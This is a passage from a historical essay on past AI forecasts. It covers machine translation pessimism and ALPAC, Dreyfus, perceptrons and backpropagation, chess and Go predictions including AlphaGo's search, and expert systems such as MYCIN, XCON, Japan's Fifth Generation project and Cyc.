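Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He said this would require a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had made a serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same.

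He also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English words. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four cuts this to 3⁴ = 81, but the remaining choices are the hard ones. He expected them to take many times the effort already spent, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

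Most of Bar-Hillel's argument holds up well. He had found a real obstacle that the optimists had missed, and his practical advice, to have a human editor correct machine translations, was sensible. But he treated two predictions as one. The first, that good automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, was right for decades. The second was that no *imaginable* program could do it, and his only support was that nobody had yet thought of one. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated the stronger claim two years later, writing that it now seemed "quite certain" to a growing minority, himself included, that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

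### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the government agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess it. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories executive who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait for his bets to pay off. The committee reported in November 1966. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the report, concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

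The evidence was strong. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group still needed people to correct its machine translations to make them useful, and this took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a test with Russian physics papers, people reading uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower and understood 29% less than people reading human translations. Correcting the machine translations narrowed these gaps to 11% and 13%.

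The committee also printed samples from four systems, all translating the same article on space biology. One system often could not choose between meanings and printed them all, as in "momentary/transitory/short orbital flights". Another, essentially the Georgetown system, called guinea pigs "maritime piglets". The committee pointed out that the 1954 sentences had been easier to read. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw, because it set a program built for a few chosen sentences against general systems, two of them still experimental, working on unprepared text. The comparison was certainly unfair to the later systems, but it did show that people should have concluded very little from the 1954 sentences.

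ALPAC did not say that machine translation was impossible. It thought the technology was very unlikely to arrive suddenly, but wrote that "no one can guarantee" that it would not. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who ran MIT's translation project. He agreed that unedited machine translation served no useful purpose at the time, but was convinced that it would one day be feasible and economical. The committee objected partly because the government already had more translators than it could keep busy. Another chapter, the National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, recommended supporting basic research on language with computers.

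Hutchins writes that for years an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about", and that American funding largely dried up for about two decades. He adds that people exaggerate ALPAC's part in this, because Georgetown had received no funding after 1963 and projects at two other universities continued into the 1970s. He also thinks ten years of research cost nearer $12–13 million than the committee's often-quoted $20 million.

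### Translation systems in 2025 and 2026

Bar-Hillel's prediction of "never" has proved wrong. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports how professional annotators judged human and machine translations for 15 language pairs, using texts deliberately made harder than in earlier years. The human translation was in the top group for only six pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the other systems in 14 pairs. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialised terms and grammatical gender.

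Developers trained the neural networks in these systems on enormous quantities of text instead of writing a universal encyclopedia. By learning to predict that text, the networks learned many facts about boxes, playpens and much else that Bar-Hillel had assumed someone would have to supply.

He also expected machines to need human editors to correct the meaning, not just to polish the style. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared a human translation with systems that are now old, such as Claude 3.5, and found nearly the reverse. The machine translations were more accurate but less fluent than the human one. On a combined score, the two best systems and the human translation were statistically tied.

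Machine translations still contain many errors, however. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) examined 5,000 real-world translations by the team's previous model and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of them. The new model covers 102 languages and reduces the share of translations with a mistranslation by 43%, which would still leave errors in roughly a third. These figures come from the team's own automatic grader and may be unreliable. In the 2025 comparison, an earlier Hunyuan system came first on automatic scores for all but one language pair, but human judges placed it well below the best.

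Human editing may still improve machine translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used another automatic score to rank that year's entries. Machine translations that people had edited came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. Without human judgements, nobody can tell whether this reflects the quality of the translations or a bias in the scoring program.

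People accept unedited machine translations for most purposes. *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026) reports that more than a billion people a month use Google's translation tools, which cover almost 250 languages and translate about a trillion words a month.

### Dreyfus on digital computers

Dreyfus extended the pessimism about translation to AI as a whole. He was teaching philosophy at MIT when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US Air Force. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and took this as a sign that they would soon turn lead into gold.

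Dreyfus found the same history in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Researchers had an early success on a simple task, made grand claims, ran into unexpected difficulties and lost heart. This was a good outside view. Simon's deadlines, including the one for chess, were two years away and plainly unlikely to be met. Dreyfus compared researchers who claimed progress to a man who climbs a tree and says he is getting closer to the moon.

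Dreyfus was also right about why progress had slowed. Computers of the time checked explicit possibilities one after another, and programmers used rules of thumb to shorten the search. People seem to notice what matters in a situation without listing the alternatives. They also tolerate ambiguity. In one of his examples, "stay near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to an astronaut walking on the moon. The listener understands "near" from the situation, without needing an exact definition. Programs based on hand-written rules struggled with this kind of context for decades.

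Dreyfus drew the wrong conclusion from it. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for what digital computers could do. He answered "nothing directly" to the question of what researchers could do at the time to build intelligent machines. He recommended that people and computers work together in the short run, and he looked to non-digital machines in the long run. He hedged with "may", and he later denied having said that AI was impossible. But anyone who took his advice would have stopped trying to build intelligence on digital computers, and every leading AI system of 2026 runs on them.

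Dreyfus mistakenly treated a digital computer as the same thing as a program of explicit rules about the world. A digital computer follows exact rules at the level of its circuits, but those rules can describe how to adjust the connections in a neural network, without mentioning crowds, astronauts or the meaning of "near". A defender could fairly say that Dreyfus was right about the programs he had studied, and that deep learning succeeded by abandoning the approach he attacked, but this doesn't support his conclusion about digital computers.

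Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work "very prescient" and think it could have improved the field if he had been less hostile. They admit that in 1965 AI researchers would have seemed much more reliable than Dreyfus because he was an outsider. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he isn't confident.

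### The perceptron and the XOR problem

A digital computer ran a learning network seven years before Dreyfus's paper. In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, showed reporters a simulation on an IBM 704. After about fifty attempts it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The US Navy was paying for the research, and the New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the finished machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The first model was expected to take about a year and cost $100,000. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

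His device, the perceptron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it is not. After each wrong answer, the learning procedure adjusts the weights slightly to move the total towards the right answer. If some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure will find one. But for some very simple tasks, no such weights exist.

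The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. The perceptron has to satisfy four conditions:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *w*₁ > *t*.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

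Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Under the first condition, *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least *t*. This means *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so more training or computing power cannot help.

A second layer solves the problem. Let unit A output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and let unit B output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit then outputs 1 if A − B > 0.5.

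| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Minsky and Papert's judgement, and backpropagation

Minsky and Papert knew, as researchers had since the 1940s, that networks with enough layers could compute any logical function. The theorems in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) concern machines with only one layer of adjustable weights, fed by fixed units that each receive input from part of a picture. They proved, for instance, that such a machine cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece unless some of those units receive input from more points as the picture gets larger.

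Networks with several layers were difficult to train. Choosing weights by hand, as for A and B, is impractical in a network of thousands of units.

When the output is wrong, Rosenblatt's procedure cannot identify which hidden units, those between input and output, caused the error. Minsky and Papert reported their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to several layers would be "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, so they were more careful than their reputation suggests. But they had no theorem to support it, and readers could easily give it as much weight as the proofs around it.

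David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how to assign the blame. Their method, backpropagation, replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. For a weight *w* leading into a hidden unit with output *h*, in a network with final output *y* and error *E*, the chain rule of calculus gives

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

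The computer calculates these factors backwards from the output, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The networks learned XOR and harder problems of the same type, and the three researchers wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism had been "misplaced". Others, including Paul Werbos in 1974, had found versions of the method earlier but attracted little notice.

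Backpropagation was not guaranteed to find the best weights. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that little of significance had changed since 1969, and they doubted that successes on small problems would carry over to large ones. Their doubt was reasonable given the field's history, but the deep networks that became dominant after 2012 learned by backpropagation.

Historians disagree about how much damage the book did. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in a standard textbook, quoted by Muehlhauser, that funding for neural networks "soon dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of the book. Minsky and Papert replied to such accounts that progress had already almost stopped for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, also found that researchers had been leaving the field before 1969. But Minsky and Papert's arguments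 had circulated for several years before publication, so they may have contributed to this early decline. The book probably sped up and justified a retreat that had already begun.

### The Gödel argument

Lucas's argument of 1961, which the physicist Roger Penrose developed in books published in 1989 and 1994, would limit every possible computer. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so the human mind cannot be such a system. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this tacitly assumes a real program resembles an ideal reasoner that instantly knows everything its rules imply. Real programs, like people, can make mistakes and be inconsistent. It is also unclear whether people can see the truth of their own Gödel statements, since they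 would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. AI systems proved several famous open conjectures in 2026, which counts heavily against the weaker prediction that Gödel's theorem would keep machines from doing advanced mathematics. The proofs do not refute the original argument, because any computer-checked proof is by definition within the reach of a formal system, and the argument concerns a statement that the system in question cannot prove.

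### From one method to all machines

The three earlier claims all began with a sound finding about one method. Dictionaries and rules about neighbouring words could not handle the toy box example, searching through explicit possibilities could not handle ordinary context, and a single layer of weights could not compute XOR. To conclude that machines in general had reached a limit, each critic also had to assume that no other method would do better, and none had much evidence for this. The alternative that eventually worked was already known in outline, since networks that learned from examples had existed since the 1950s.

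The critics could not fairly be expected to foresee deep learning, since the networks of the 1960s did nothing useful with language and nobody could train several layers of them well. But they could have limited their forecasts to the methods they had examined, as Yngve did in his letter to ALPAC. He agreed that current systems had failed and said that the field lacked basic knowledge it would need, but he thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon someone would obtain it.

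## Chess was forecast too early and Go too late

When Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, the best program was MIT's Mac Hack Six, which *Computers, Chess, and Cognition* (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990) describes as better than most casual players. It took another thirty years for a program to beat the world champion. By then many people expected the board game Go to take much longer, perhaps a century, but a program beat a top player nineteen years later.

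### Why researchers studied chess

Early AI researchers studied chess because they thought a few principles lay behind all intelligence, which they could isolate in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply to other problems. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled the researchers' faith that the essence of great chess playing would reveal "the core of human intellectual behavior". People often compared chess to the fruit fly, *Drosophila*, which geneticists study because it is convenient and what they learn applies to other species.

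There was evidence against this at the time, since many brilliant people play chess badly and brilliant chess players are often unexceptional at everything else. Simon also had little evidence about chess itself. He, Newell and Shaw were working on a chess program, but according to a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki, the program had never played a tournament game when he made his forecast.

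### What chess programs needed

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. It can't follow them all to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of moves and scores each position using a formula called an evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, then adjusts for factors such as king safety. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will choose its best move.

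At first, most researchers wanted chess programs to examine only the moves a person would consider. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that this approach never made much progress, because people find good moves by recognising patterns and programs were bad at that. In the late 1970s, a program from Northwestern University succeeded by examining every legal move instead. Its developers thought it played like a typical keen tournament player. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players who would beat a typical keen tournament player about nine times out of ten. Later measurements showed that looking one move further ahead made a program strong enough to win about four games in five against the same program without the extra move.

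Deep Blue took this approach much further. In its 1997 match against Kasparov, it used 480 specialised chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*). Kasparov examined about two positions a second, according to Schaeffer (2001) in *A Gamut of Games*.

Speed alone was not enough to beat Kasparov. An earlier version that examined 50 to 100 million positions a second lost to him 4–2 in February 1996. The team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the next fifteen months on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed weaknesses that the games against Kasparov had exposed. The improved machine won 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, but it also had more than twice as many chips, so it is unclear from the result how much of the improvement came from better evaluation.

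Very little of the work on chess helped with other problems. Deep Blue's features described pawns, rooks and kings, and its search worked because a chess player has few legal moves to choose from. McCarthy later made the same point about search, in a remark quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Some people had given up on chess as a model problem for AI well before Deep Blue won. In the preface to Marsland and Schaeffer's book, the computer scientist Ken Thompson hoped that Go would take over the role "where chess has failed".

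### David Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the chess champion of Scotland, beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a conference in Edinburgh. McCarthy said a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and their host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet, as Levy recalls in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982). Levy was earning only £895 a year, but he was "so confident", he says in *The history of computer chess part 5*.

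Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977 because no program was good enough, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In August 1978 he won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3.5–1.5 in Toronto, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*.

Levy's bet was a good forecast. It had a deadline and a clear test, and he understood both chess and how badly programs played it. But in 1973 he went further, in a passage that PaperBackSwap reproduces. He wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and he was right about that too. He was also "tempted to speculate" that no program would earn the title of International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". His reason was the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades.

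In December 1989 Levy, himself an International Master, lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. A computer beat the world champion eight years later. Levy was right that there had been few new ideas, but chess programs turned out to need faster computers more than new ideas. His wording was tentative, so this was a milder error than a flat "never". Other experts were still unsure in 1984, when a conference panel could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

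### A hundred years, then ten

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Two months after Deep Blue's victory, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and a Go fan. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he said, adding that it might take even longer. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months.

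Go programmers were pessimistic too. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, but the offer expired in 2000. The newspaper reported that programmers hoped for an extension of "another century or two".

Go programs improved greatly after 2006, when the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced a new kind of search. In 2014 his program, Crazy Stone, beat a Japanese professional after starting with four extra stones on the board, a very large advantage. The American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"* (2014) explains that the match followed the UEC Cup, a yearly computer tournament whose finalists play a professional. When the Wired reporter asked Coulom when a program would win without extra stones, he answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter thought even that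 might be too optimistic.

It took less than two years. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) announced the result the following January in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, noting that people had thought it "at least a decade away". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

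### The arithmetic behind the pessimism

If a player has *b* legal moves on each turn and a game lasts *d* moves, there are about *b*^*d* possible games. Silver and colleagues give typical values of *b* = 35 and *d* = 80 for chess, and *b* = 250 and *d* = 150 for Go. A program can't search either game to the end, so it is more useful to compare how long it needs to look a fixed distance ahead. The last three rows below assume a search 14 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately.

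| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves per turn | 35 | 250 |
| Moves in a game | 80 | 150 |
| Possible games | about 10¹²³ | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| Sequences of 14 moves | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 × 10³³ |
| Sequences left after good pruning | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Time at 200 million positions a second | about 5 minutes | about 10 years |

With alpha-beta pruning, a program that has found that move A leads to an advantage can drop move B as soon as it finds one reply to B that gives the opponent at least a draw. At best, this reduces the number of move sequences to about its square root. The New York Times made a similar calculation for Go, with 200 legal moves per turn, and concluded that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a single move.

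Programmers also had no good evaluation function for Go, so waiting would not have solved the problem. All the stones are identical, so counting them reveals little, and a single stone can turn a large, secure-looking territory into a loss. Experts can often see whether a group of stones is safe but struggle to explain how they know. Brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go", according to David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs of the 1990s.

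Hsu disagreed, arguing in 2007 that better pruning, reuse of results from local battles, and a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue would produce a champion within ten years. A program reached that level a year before his deadline, but not by the method he predicted. He did not expect Coulom's kind of search to matter much, whereas Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a reply on a Go programming blog, called it the most promising direction. Judging Hsu's forecast by its date alone would credit an argument that had little to do with what happened.

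### How AlphaGo avoided the search

Coulom's method is called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays many quick games from that point to the end, choosing the moves partly at random, and counts how often each side wins. Each game follows a single line of play, so a thousand games of 150 moves require only 150,000 moves. The program doesn't need a formula for judging unfinished positions because it can score a finished game by the rules. It then spends more time on the moves that have done well so far.

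The drawback is that fast, partly random games are a poor guide to what good players would do. By 2014 the best programs using this method had reached strong amateur level. AlphaGo added two kinds of neural network.

A policy network estimates how likely an expert would be to play each legal move. DeepMind trained one on 30 million positions from games on an internet Go server. On new positions, it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A later version improved by playing against other versions of itself and, without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program.

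A value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained one on complete human games, it memorised the results and did badly on new positions. They therefore had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. A single estimate from this network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

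AlphaGo combined these networks in a search that repeated four steps many times before each move.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of *Q* + *u*. *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N* is how often the search has already tried it. For a move with *P* = 0.4, the bonus is proportional to 0.4 at first and to 0.1 after three tries. The search therefore starts with moves an expert would probably play but turns to others if those do badly.
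2. **Expansion.** When the program reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far, it can add a new position, and the policy network supplies the probabilities for the moves that follow.
3. **Evaluation.** The program scores the position as (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*. Here *v* is the value network's estimate and *z* is the result of one quick game played to the end. Equal weights (λ = 0.5) worked best.
4. **Updating.** The program uses the score to revise *Q* and *N* for every move on the path.

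After searching, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often. The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and the value network reduced how far ahead the program had to look. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

The pessimists' arithmetic was correct, and AlphaGo did not need a machine that could overcome it. Fotland was also right that a program would have to "play smart like a person". The mistake was to assume that programmers would have to write down what experts know. Fotland had given his own program about 1,100 patterns by hand, and progress at that rate would have been slow. AlphaGo learned its patterns from examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a successor that learned without any human games.

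### How the two errors differ

Simon and his colleagues expected too much from the rules of thumb in their early programs, which they thought would soon produce a chess champion. Many researchers also thought that whatever produced a chess champion would work for intelligence in general. Hut was right that the Go programs of 1997 were weak, but a forecast covering a century is mostly about future research, and he expected too little from methods nobody had yet invented.

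An outside view would have helped him. The first complete chess program appeared in 1958, and a program beat the world champion 39 years later. The first Go program that could beat a complete beginner dates from 1968, so the same interval would have suggested 2007 for Go. Because Go is harder and chess is only one precedent, a sensible forecaster in 1997 might have added a decade or two and given a wide range, which would probably have included 2016.

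Simon was more overconfident than Hut. Simon said flatly that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, while Hut, who did not work on AI, said only that winning at Go "may" take a hundred. Coulom's estimate was hardly overconfident, because he openly doubted it.

The belief that had misled the chess researchers persisted after Deep Blue. The New York Times wrote in 1997 that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". But the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol could only play Go.

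## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project

Fotland's hand-written Go patterns followed an approach that had turned AI into a business in the 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University and others argued that experts do well mainly because they know a lot about their subject, and less because they reason in a special way. If so, a program could match a specialist by applying enough of the specialist's rules. Expert systems built on this idea did a few jobs very well. Forecasters then assumed the method would keep working with many more rules and much broader subjects.

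### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides such a system into a knowledge base, which contains the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. Programmers could therefore add a rule without changing the rest of the program. A short chain looks like this:

1. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), is shaped like a rod and grows without oxygen, then it is probably *Bacteroides* (0.6).
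2. If the organism is *Bacteroides*, then consider clindamycin (0.99), chloramphenicol (0.99) or erythromycin (0.57).

The drug rule is a shortened version of one in Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, and the other is a simplified illustration.

MYCIN usually worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug it had to identify the organism, so it searched for rules that could do that, then for the facts those rules required. If no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. Other expert systems worked forwards, drawing conclusions from the known facts.

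MYCIN's certainty factors ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, the program combined them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8, so extra supporting evidence raised the total but never past 1. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

### A blinded test, and why hospitals never used MYCIN

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries as MYCIN. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written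 them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases with majority approval, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 |
| Junior doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 |

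MYCIN also chose drugs that covered the true cause in all ten cases, as did three of the specialists. The results are good evidence that it prescribed at a specialist's level for meningitis, but weak evidence that it was better than the specialists, because it beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80 in only ten cases. The test also began with a prepared summary, so somebody else had already examined the patient and recorded the findings.

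No hospital used MYCIN routinely. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they didn't try to put it into routine use because they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons" unrelated to the quality of its advice. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour.

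Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, and money to extend the rules was hard to find. The developers stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of its knowledge outdated. The team applied what it had learned to its next system, ONCOCIN, which helped manage chemotherapy and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in 1981. Doctors needed only five to seven minutes at the terminal, and the session replaced a paper form.

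### XCON's savings and its upkeep

The best argument for expert systems came from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. Its customers chose their own components, and their orders sometimes included parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. DEC had employees check every order, which slowed production, and its earlier attempts to automate the job had failed. In 1979 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University and several colleagues wrote an expert system called R1 to check the orders, which DEC renamed XCON.

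By 1986 XCON was saving DEC an estimated $40 million a year, according to Russell and Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. By 1988 DEC had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100, with another 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. Nearly every large American company had an AI group. Forecasters who were optimistic about expert systems in the mid-1980s could cite real savings, which Simon could not do in 1957.

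But XCON needed constant work. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee, reports that XCON had about 750 rules when it arrived at DEC in 1980 and could not yet handle every order. The engineers who took it over had little experience with AI and needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and within a few more years it had 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC eventually trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

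*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules. About half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new programming language and began rewriting the system in it.

Rules in an expert system can depend on what other rules have concluded or done, so adding one was harder than it had looked. It had looked easy because each rule was a separate statement. A new rule that places a disk drive in the first cabinet with enough room may be sensible by itself, yet fill a space that a later rule needs for a power supply. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 possible pairs, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs don't interact, but a programmer who changes a rule has to find the ones that do.

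Expert systems also failed abruptly when a case fell outside their subject. In 1984 McCarthy described telling MYCIN about a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. He noted that this would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of the diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN had rules about bacteria and drugs but no general understanding of what keeps a patient alive. A doctor would have noticed the omission, so MYCIN could still be useful to doctors, but it wasn't safe to use without one.

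XCON avoided most of this trouble because DEC made the components and could describe them exactly. It was also probably worth maintaining, since the $40 million it saved each year would pay for many programmers. Few other jobs combined such a well-defined subject with such large savings, so XCON's success was a poor guide to the value of the average expert system.

### The Fifth Generation project

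In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers, and work began in 1982. The machines were meant to use many processors at once to draw logical inferences quickly, and to converse with people in ordinary language. The early plans included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

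Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought the project to a wide American audience in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing and called for a national response. They thought the project was unlikely to succeed completely within ten years, but expected even partial success to have great economic value. In response to Japan's project, American firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), and Britain restored funding for AI that it had cut after the Lighthill report.

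Japan spent about 54 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on the programme. By 1992 its researchers had built working parallel computers and software for them, but nothing that could converse or translate as planned. The machines had almost no commercial use, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The project had concentrated on the wrong obstacle. Its engineers made logical inference faster, but people still had to supply the rules, and nobody knew how to do that for ordinary conversation. Cheap mass-produced processors also improved so quickly that specialised machines lost much of their advantage. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right to expect only partial success, but that success had little of the economic value they had forecast.

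### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who joined MCC in 1984, tried to supply the missing knowledge. He had written programs that made discoveries using rules of thumb, but they stopped making new ones once they had exhausted the rules he gave them. He concluded that a machine needs common sense. In his project, Cyc, he set out to write that common sense down by hand, including basic facts such as that a person can't be in two places at once. This was close to the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had dismissed in 1960.

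Lenat (1995) defended the plan using Bar-Hillel's example of boxes and pens, which he called trivial for a program that already knows a little about such objects. But a program learns "at the fringe" of what it already knows, so it needs some common sense before it can pick up more from books. Lenat proposed to "prime the pump" with a million hand-written statements. Cyc would then learn the rest by reading, and would eventually run its own scientific experiments.

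Lenat planned this first stage to last ten years. In 1986 he estimated that it would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. An obituary reposted as PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* says he knew from the start that the project could take decades or even centuries. He may have come to think so later, but that doesn't fit the estimate he published in 1986.

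Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), based on archival research, puts Cyc's final size at about 30 million statements, its cost at $200 million and the effort at 2,000 person-years. Lenat's doubled estimate of the work was therefore about right. The number of statements was at least sixty times what he had expected, although the later total probably includes simpler statements than the rules he had in mind in 1986. His most serious error was about what the work would achieve. He repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was near, but Cyc never began to learn by itself as he had planned. Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence and adds that secrecy at Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse.

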